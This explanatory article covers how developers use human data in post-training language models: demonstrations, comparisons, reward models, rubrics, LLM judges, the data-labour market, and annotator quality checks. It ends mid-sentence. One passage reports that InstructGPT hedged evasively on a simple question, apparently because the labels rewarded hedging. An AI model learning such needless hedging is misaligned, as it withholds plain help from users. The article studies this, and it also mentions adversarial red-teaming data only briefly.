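# Human data in building language models: fine-tuning, preference data and LLM judges

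## What human data is and where it enters the building of a model

Human data is material that people write or judge so that developers can train or test a language model. Some of it is prose, such as an answer for the model to imitate. The rest is judgements about which of two answers is better, what a good answer must contain, or whether a particular answer is acceptable. Most of the people who produce it are paid contractors, called annotators or labelers. Developers use much less human data than web text, which models are trained on first, but it matters because training on web text alone does not produce a model that does what its users ask.

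### What a pretrained model does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. This training treats an instruction like any other text, so the model continues it with whatever would plausibly follow it on a web page, whether or not that carries out the instruction.

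Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) has an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at the AI company OpenAI. A user who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get something about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. This was useless as an answer but a sensible enough continuation, since a page with one writing exercise on it often has several.

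A pretrained model often still has the ability to answer. Annotators rated GPT-3's output much higher when Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples before the instruction, a technique called few-shot prompting. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the further training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, on the grounds that it took less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

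### One prompt through the four stages

Post-training usually means all the training after pretraining. It has three main stages, and testing follows them. Laboratories repeat stages and change their order, but the human contribution to each is fairly settled. The table follows Leike's Moon prompt through the three stages and testing. Its entries are invented, but real projects record the same kinds of fields.

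| Stage | What a person supplies | Record for "Explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstration | The prompt and one response: "Three people flew to the Moon in a rocket. Two of them walked on it and picked up rocks. Then they all came home." |
| Preference tuning | Comparison | The prompt; response A, the three sentences above; response B, a page on thrust and orbits; choice: A |
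| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Rubric or answer key | The prompt, no response, and weighted criteria: states that people walked on the Moon (5); uses words a six-year-old knows (4); has at most five sentences (2) |
| Evaluation | Verdict | The prompt; a new response from the model under test; overall quality 6 out of 7; follows the instruction: yes; invents facts: no |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce the responses in a set of demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt with a response that a person has written, edited or approved. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, raising the probability of each next token, but the text now shows an instruction and someone carrying it out. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training, shows that most projects store each demonstration as a list of messages, each with a role (system,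 user or assistant) and its text. Software then turns the list into a single string, with markers at the start and end of every message.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of training a model to imitate demonstrations. The training objective does not distinguish important departures from a demonstration, such as a made-up fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the bad ones. One good explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old cannot rule out all the ways such an explanation can go wrong.

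Preference tuning therefore uses comparisons instead. In a comparison, an annotator chooses the better of two responses to one prompt, and need not be able to write either of them. At this stage researchers start to call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the policy is usually written π(y | x).

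In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts how much people would prefer it. They then train the policy to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A stored choice is hard to interpret without knowing what question the annotator was answering. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had annotators chat with a model and pick one of two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. Annotators asking for help chose the more helpful and honest reply, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour were told to choose the more harmful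 one. Both sets of records consist of two texts and a choice, so a developer who merged them without noting the instruction would be training on opposite preferences.

In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, people define success in advance instead of labelling responses. They specify the correct answer to a mathematics problem, for example, or a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. The policy then produces responses, software checks them, and the result serves as the reward. Many prompts have no single right answer, so developers grade responses to them against a rubric, a list of written criteria that are often weighted. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* dates the growth of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025. It reprints a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Half of the rubric's ten criteria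 are hard rules, for instance that the response has exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period, and the other half are looser principles about clarity and style.

A program can count the sentences in an account of the Moon landing, but someone or something has to read the account to decide whether a six-year-old would know the words. In training, this is usually done by an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person. Models also draft many of the grading rubrics. Lambert reprints a prompt for having a model write 7 to 20 criteria from a science question and a reference answer. In that case, a person may contribute only the question and the reference answer.

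Evaluation comes last. A verdict is a judgement of a response, used to measure a model or a judge. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate each response overall from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data.

While producing training data for that project, the annotators put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, their instructions were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared about those most. The verdicts therefore measured the model against a somewhat different standard from the one used in its training.

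### From robot clips to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from comparisons to large neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. The aim was to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a formula. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. For each pair they chose a clip, declared a tie or said that they could not compare the two. A choice took three to five seconds on average. The database stored the two clips and the choice, counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, and left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. While the contractors kept adding choices, a reward model learned from them and the policy trained on the rewards that model predicted.

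Experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The experiments needed so little human time because a reward model, rather than a person, provided the feedback on more than 99% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. They started from a model already fine-tuned on summaries that the posters themselves had written. After training on comparisons, annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because training on comparisons had made the summaries longer. Controlling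 for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained models over the human summaries by about five percentage points, but annotators still preferred the largest of these models, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

InstructGPT, the subject of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, extended the recipe from one task to whatever customers happened to type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The work had three steps:

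1. Annotators wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The training set had 12,725 prompts.
2. Annotators ranked several responses to each of 33,207 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning against the reward model, on 31,144 prompts with no human labels, and penalised it for drifting far from where it had started.

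The 33,207 figure counts prompts, and for each one an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The 12,725 figure overstates the number of separately written instructions. Annotators often wrote one instruction with several examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from it by varying which examples appeared in the prompt. For prompts that annotators had written, half the demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter.

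Annotators wrote 11,295 of the prompts for the first step, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that could not follow them. Once an early version of InstructGPT was in use, customers supplied 26,584 of the prompts for the second step and all of those for the third.

Annotators preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The 71% figure is the fairer measure of what the human data added, because the prompt had shown GPT-3 what an answer looks like. Few-shot prompting, demonstrations and comparisons each improved on the step before. A separate group of annotators, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.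 However, they came through the same two companies, so the result is little evidence of what people outside that pool of workers would prefer.

### What has changed since 2022

Models now write most demonstrations. According to Lambert, stronger models produce better responses than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The lecture also lists specialised professional work, such as healthcare and law, among the tasks that still need people. An early sign of this shift came when Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write example conversations. Annotators preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the researchers warned against reading much into that for real-world tasks.

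The scale has grown too. Around the time of InstructGPT, some 10,000 good human-written examples could put a model at the front of the field. Training can now involve more prompts than forty contractors could answer carefully in any reasonable time. Lambert cites the example of Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe from 2024, which used about a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning, another million for preference tuning, and 10,000 to 100,000 for the reinforcement learning that follows.

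Comparisons have a more mixed history. Academic experiments find that preference labels from models work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, as Lambert reports. The laboratories' own documents are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists data generated by other models among its training material and says that paid workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in post-training. Neither document gives quantities, so an outsider cannot tell how much of these models' behaviour results from human choices.

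Grading has shifted away from people more than any other stage. LLM judges now do most of it, mainly because they cost a small fraction of what human graders cost. People still create the test questions and reference labels that make a judge's scores meaningful.

### Noise and bias

Annotators make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Label noise consists of errors that do not follow any feature of the responses. For example, a tired teacher choosing the better essay in each pair might get one pair in twenty wrong, with no pattern to the mistakes. If another teacher likes neat handwriting and lets it decide whenever two essays are close in quality, the resulting errors are systematic bias, because they follow a feature of the responses.

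Collecting more labels reduces random errors but doesn't correct a bias the labelers share. If three tired teachers judge each pair and make mistakes independently, taking the majority vote lowers the error rate from one in 20 to about one in 140. If all three favor neat handwriting, they will agree on the same wrong answers. Their pupils can also learn to write neatly to win their approval, whereas random errors give them nothing to learn.

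Christiano and colleagues allowed for random mistakes in their reward model by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong even when the choice is obvious. Real disagreement is much larger on open-ended prompts. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had a single annotator to save money. Disagreement can come from mistakes or from differences of taste, and the agreement rate doesn't separate the two. It also cannot be used to detect biases that all the annotators share.

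As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human data "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from models low-noise and high-bias. This is only a comparison, and human labels can be biased too. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their own instructions caused this. They had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, so the annotators may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. If so, adding more annotators with the same instructions would have made the labels more consistent without making the model less evasive.

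## Deciding which human data to buy and how much

Before commissioning any data, a developer has to decide whether to spend on demonstrations or comparisons, either of which can come from people or models. Some comparisons need no judge. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a poem with every sentence starting with the letter g. The developer runs a model once with that constraint and once without it, and stores the first poem as the better response. In mathematics, a correct answer can be labelled as preferred to a wrong one. It makes sense to collect these free labels first and pay only for the judgements that software can't make.

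### Demonstrations or comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how to split a fixed data budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each run started from a pretrained model and used 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. The researchers fine-tuned on the demonstrations first, then trained on the comparisons with DPO.

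They repeated this for four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering general requests helpfully, following precise instructions, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. For the first two, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between each response and a reference response. For the other two, standard tests measured how many instructions the model followed and how many problems it got right.

Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, the best mixes contained more comparisons. The split could matter as much as the size of the budget. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. On mathematics, the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone, but extra demonstrations bring steeply diminishing returns, so even a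 small gain in accuracy can take thousands more examples.

Using no demonstrations worked badly. The smallest models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Training on demonstrations first, with less than 10% of the budget, raised mathematics results by 15 to 20%.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the responses to mathematics problems. The training examples solved each problem in numbered steps, while the pretrained model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when told to show steps. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so it discouraged the switch to numbered steps. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model attempted steps but rambled. Asked for the price of a pair of boots, it wrote the same useless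 sum five times and never reached an answer. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons solved the problem in three steps. Weakening DPO's penalty helped slightly.

There are several reasons not to copy these shares exactly. The models were small by current standards. All the comparisons existed before training began, so the experiments don't cover RLHF with a reward model or new comparisons collected as the model improves. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations, scored the responses used in the mathematics comparisons, and judged two of the other tasks. The study also treated prompts as free.

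The accounting for mathematics also leaves out 1,000 demonstrations, which the researchers had already used to fine-tune the copy of Llama that wrote the responses being compared. Even the runs with "no" demonstrations therefore depended on some. Someone starting from nothing would have to obtain those demonstrations, or borrow a better model, to get responses worth comparing. This strengthens the case for buying a few demonstrations first.

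### How prices change the split

The shares so far are based on the number of examples, as if a demonstration cost the same as a comparison. When GPT-4o did the work, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they used figures from earlier papers of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, which are roughly equal. They then recalculated their results for mathematics and instruction following at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most of these ratios, it was still best to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. Spending mostly on demonstrations made sense only with a small budget, or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

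A worked example shows why a share of the examples is not a share of the money. Suppose the budget is B, a demonstration costs d, a comparison costs c, and demonstrations are to make up a share s of the examples. The number of examples the budget buys is

N = B / (s × d + (1 − s) × c)

The table uses a budget of $10,000 and a price of $1 per comparison.

| Price of a demonstration | Demonstrations as a share of examples | Demonstrations bought | Comparisons bought | Share of money spent on demonstrations |
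|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 25% |
| $10 | 25% | 769 | 2,308 | 77% |
| $10 | 10% | 526 | 4,737 | 53% |

At the higher price, keeping a quarter of the examples as demonstrations uses more than three quarters of the budget and cuts the total to about 3,100 examples. Reducing the share to a tenth leaves 526 demonstrations, 243 fewer, and adds more than 2,400 comparisons. The experiments support the split in this last row, since the budget is well above 1,000 examples and some demonstrations remain. Whether 526 are enough depends on how much the desired responses differ from what the pretrained model already writes. Demonstrations matter more for teaching a new format for mathematical reasoning than for changing the tone.

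Expert work can raise the ratio far above 10:1. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work with Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to produce training data. On one project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and each task took several hours. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, which is 13.5 times the price of a $10 comparison and 135 times the price of a $1 one. The products are not quite equivalent, since the buyer of the expert task also gets a prompt and a rubric, but the price gap helps explain why developers take ordinary demonstrations from a stronger model and save experts for what that model gets wrong.

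### People or models

As of 2026, a human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, according to Lambert, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Ten thousand comparisons cost $10,000 to $100,000 from people and under $100 from a model. The difference is likely to grow, because models keep getting better for the price and human labour does not get cheaper. Computing for fine-tuning adds little to the cost at this scale. Raghavendra and colleagues could train on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75.

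Human and model labels are both noisy and biased, so the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but less biased, and model labels the reverse, describes neither well. Lambert also cites work showing that models are inconsistent evaluators, which adds noise to their labels. Several studies found that models prefer their own responses to those of other models, a bias that human annotators can't have in the same form. But according to Lambert, people favor flattery, long answers and certain kinds of formatting, and tend to let the opening of a response decide their choice.

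The rule is more useful as a guide to which errors a buyer can pay to remove. If annotators choose correctly 75% of the time, a majority vote of five independent annotators is right about 90% of the time, for five times the price. Asking one model the same question five times reduces its inconsistency, but if the model is biased toward its own style, that bias will probably affect all five answers and remain in the majority vote.

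Studies that found model labels as good as human ones deserve some caution. Lambert notes that some of the early ones tested the resulting models only on chat, and it is still unclear in which subjects model labels do better. If one model supplies the training labels and a similar model grades the results, a bias they share will look like an improvement. A fair comparison of labellers needs a test that doesn't depend on a similar model, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or new judgments from people.

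Many projects combine human and model feedback. NVIDIA used both human comparisons from Scale AI and model feedback for several of its Nemotron models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model chooses the response that fits them better, so people contribute a short document instead of thousands of choices. Lambert advises newcomers to try model feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Given the prices, his advice is sensible, as long as someone checks early on what the model's labels reward.

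### Sending only the hard cases to people

A more selective mix sends difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. According to Lambert's summary of later studies, this worked best when the tests included some reasoning as well as chat. If a comparison costs $10 from a person and one cent from a model, 10,000 comparisons cost $100,000 using only people. Sending 10% to people costs $10,000 for their work and $90 for the model's. Nearly all the money still goes to people, so the total depends almost entirely on how many comparisons are classed as difficult.

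The developer has to identify those cases before paying for the human label. One possible signal is disagreement among several reward models, or among several versions of one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a similar signal for a related purpose, choosing which responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 openly available models wrote candidate responses. A group of small neural networks then scored every candidate. The average of their scores was the predicted quality, and the spread was the uncertainty. The system picked two responses, a large language model judged between them, and the networks trained on the result before the next batch.

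The best selection rules selected pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other. They matched or beat earlier ways of building preference datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. A model supplied every label, so the experiment doesn't show how much a buyer of human labels would save.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested a method that needs no labels. It pairs a response from a very small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumes the larger model's response is better. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used this method, but in Melikidze and colleagues' tests it worked well only with DPO.

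A buyer can look for pairs with a clear winner and still pay people to judge difficult ones, because a pair can be difficult for two reasons. The responses may be almost equally good, in which case the pair teaches a model little, whoever labels it. Or it may take a specialist to see that one response is dangerously wrong. The difference in quality can then be very large, and an expert's time may be worth the money. A sensible buyer would drop the near-ties and send the specialist questions to human experts.

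If developers send people only the cases where an LLM judge is uncertain, people won't see the errors it makes with high confidence. For example, if a judge always picks the longer response with high confidence, no one will review the cases where that choice is wrong. Developers can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

### Timing a purchase

Demonstrations stay useful for fairly long, but comparisons lose value as the model changes. Because models differ in how they write, comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. A developer who buys a large stock of comparisons in advance may end up with careful judgements of mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

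Contracts for human comparisons are therefore rushed. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with a delivery each week. At $10 per comparison, that buys 50,000. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer discards more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the team's training software isn't ready by then, the deliveries continue anyway, and annotators compare responses from a model the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a finished model.

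Vendors are hard to manage too. They tend to favour large or famous customers, and buyers need to book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the resulting data or models openly, which matters a great deal to an academic group. Buyers can reduce the risk by first running the entire training process on cheap model-made comparisons, and signing a contract for human ones only once it works.

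### The market in 2026

Data work used to have a reputation for very low pay. OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing labelling to Kenyans who earned under $2 an hour for work that made ChatGPT less toxic (Fortune, 2024). Demand for professionals has since grown, mainly because developers want models to do professional work that software can't check. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report from October, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

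The top rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median advertised rates for roles open to US residents, based on the job board's own count of advertisements. On December 4, 2026, the median for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform offered more than four times the rate of the lowest-paying. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

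Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is almost $1.5 billion a year, but only about $133 per contractor per day, so very few of them can be working full days at $400 an hour. The work is also insecure. 科技迷M reports that Katya's first project stopped after two days and that a manager announced its cancellation a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the induction call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

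Mercor's growth reflects the demand for human data. The company was valued at $10 billion in 2025, and by July 2026 it was trying to raise $500 million at a $20 billion valuation (Nieva, 2026, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

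It is less certain how the cost of human data compares with the cost of computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang compared the 2024 revenues of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the leading developers' marginal computing costs for training, and estimated that the human data cost more. The estimate is rough because a data company's revenue can include work unrelated to language models, such as labelling street scenes for self-driving cars. It also excludes the large amount of computing that laboratories need to serve their users.

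Spending on human data is getting harder to define. The research group Epoch AI reports that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human data, now build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts a task and receives a score. The founder of one company that builds environments told Epoch that it was hard to say whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to generate demonstrations.

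Developers disclose little about their human data. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, released in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored the company on whether it had published particular facts about its data. Anthropic confirmed that it gets human-generated data from its own teams and various outside vendors, but withheld further details as proprietary. It scored zero on naming its main sources, on publishing the instructions given to them and on describing how workers are treated, a question that covered pay and location. The assessors found significant information about labour protections, including wellbeing standards that Anthropic expects vendors of crowd work to meet. They also noted that Anthropic's earlier research papers had included annotators' instructions, but could not tell whether the company still used them.

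## Instructing annotators and checking their work

Developers collect demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics and verdicts in much the same way. They turn an aim into a question that an annotator can answer, write guidelines, screen annotators and run a small pilot before paying for the whole job. During the main run, they mix in questions with known answers and give some items to several annotators. Someone then reads a sample of the work, revises the guidelines and sends back anything that needs redoing.

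*Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small project from start to finish. It was published by Prolific, which sells the service it describes, but the article gives prices and timings that developers rarely disclose. The project aimed to make Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, answer like a helpful pirate. The model drafted a response to each of 100 prompts, and ten people rewrote ten drafts each. The whole batch took 1 hour and 4 minutes. Each person earned £5 for about 20 minutes' work, so the 100 demonstrations cost £50 in pay. After fine-tuning on them, the model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and five people chose the better response in each pair. In total, 250 people took part in the comparisons, which were finished in 2 hours and 22 minutes.

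### Turning an aim into a question

If annotators are asked only "Which response do you prefer?", each applies their own standard. Prolific asked annotators which response was more helpful, meaning more detailed, more practical and more directly useful. People can answer that more consistently, but because the definition counts detail as helpfulness, a short response that covers everything can lose to a long one, which the developer may not have intended. The question didn't mention pirate speech, which the model had already learned from the demonstrations.

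The answer options matter too. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Without a tie option, an annotator who sees no difference has to pick a side, which adds a random choice to the data.

Guidelines for large contracts are intricate documents that cover details, corner cases and priorities. The priorities matter most when two aims conflict. Suppose an annotator must choose between two accounts of the Moon landing written for a six-year-old. One is simple enough but wrongly says that three people walked on the Moon, and the other is accurate but too hard. Guidelines that only require responses to be "clear and accurate" leave the choice to the annotator. Useful guidelines specify which aim takes priority and include a pair like this one with its answer. If Bhatia is right that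 much apparently careless annotation results from badly specified tasks, replacing the annotators won't fix it.

### Screening and piloting

Prolific admitted people who lived in the US or the UK and had English as their first language, which left about 165,000 of the more than 300,000 people recently active on the platform. Filters like these are quick, but they are weak evidence of how well someone does the task.

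*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) shows how weak screening can make annotation more expensive. Its researchers hired 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23. They still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33. In a small pilot, local students cost $68.75 per 100 usable examples. They were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, but the pilot was too small to rule out chance.

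Testing applicants on a sample of the actual work is a better way to select annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to flag sensitive text, rank model responses and write answers to sensitive prompts. They looked for at least 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

A pilot tests both the guidelines and the annotators. The developer labels perhaps 50 items, has several annotators label the same ones, and asks them to explain the answers that differ. Bhatia describes no pilot, but one could have checked whether annotators spent enough time on each choice. The 250 people made 5,000 choices, and each person took 11 minutes on average, which left about 33 seconds to read two responses and decide. That may be far too little time to judge a medical answer, even if it is plenty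 for pirate advice.

### Planted questions and repeated ones

A planted question, or golden question, is an item whose answer the developer already knows. Surveys often use a cruder version that tells people which option to select.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared the two kinds of planted question. Ninety people on Prolific each made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two responses. Two of the nine were planted. Half the participants saw these as ordinary comparisons with an obvious answer, and the other half saw an added instruction to select a particular response. The table gives the accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

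| Planted questions | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary comparisons | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better. The experiment was small, though, and the added line named a randomly chosen response. In one case, that response explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, so anyone who followed the main instruction and picked the safer response failed the check.

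Two planted questions are also too few to judge an individual, since someone guessing at random gets both right a quarter of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a random guesser passes about 5% of the time, while a person who gets 95% of clear questions right passes about 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a pool of a few tens to a hundred questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. They choose candidate pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then review them. This review is essential because a reward model can be certain and wrong, in which case annotators who answer correctly would be marked wrong.

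For matters of taste there may be no known answer to plant. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing annotators some items twice. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even careful judgements sometimes change, and δ/2 is the share of items on which they do. The probability that the two answers match is then

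P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If careful judgements change on 5% of items, δ is 0.1. An annotator who is careful 90% of the time will then give the same answer on 90.5% of repeated items, and one who is careful 60% of the time will do so on 77%.

The usual alternative is for an expert to label a sample of the annotator's items. Liu and colleagues calculated that this takes 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even under ideal conditions, because most pairs are close and two careful people often differ. Checking whether annotators answer repeated items the same way generally required fewer items. These figures come from the model and existing datasets, not from a trial with annotators. However, repeats miss consistent habits, such as always picking the longer response, because the annotator's answers will still match.

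### Pay and bonuses

Everyone in the experiment with planted questions could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by answering those questions correctly. Because everyone had this offer, the results don't show whether it improved the work. Bhatia says that fair pay recruits people quickly and keeps their effort high, but the pirate project tried only one rate for each task.

An annotator's bonus can depend on reaching a pass mark or rise steadily with the score. With a pass mark, annotators can ease off until they are just above it. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares the two schemes in theory. Under both, the employer loses something because it can't see effort directly. With n checks, that loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay and to 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter in the first case but only to a little under half in the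 second. The result assumes that annotators carefully weigh effort against expected pay.

*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a trial registered to run until the end of December 2026. It may provide direct evidence of how payments and performance bonuses affect who takes online surveys and whether those people use language models to answer.

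### What agreement measures

The simplest statistic is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters easy tasks, because people who guess also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each of two responses wins half the time, two people guessing will agree on 50% of pairs. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark 90% of responses as acceptable, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. When there are more than two annotators, or each labels only some of the items, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha,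 which also corrects for chance.

Published agreement rates for comparisons are mostly between 60% and 80%. A second group of InstructGPT annotators, who had taken no screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed among themselves on only 73%. The researchers presumably knew what they wanted, so much of their disagreement must come from the difficulty of the choices. Bai and colleagues found that researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.26 if the choices were balanced. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which more than 20% of preference labels were noisy.

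Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy under two assumptions: every pair has a right answer, and annotators make mistakes independently, with the same probability p of being right on every pair. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

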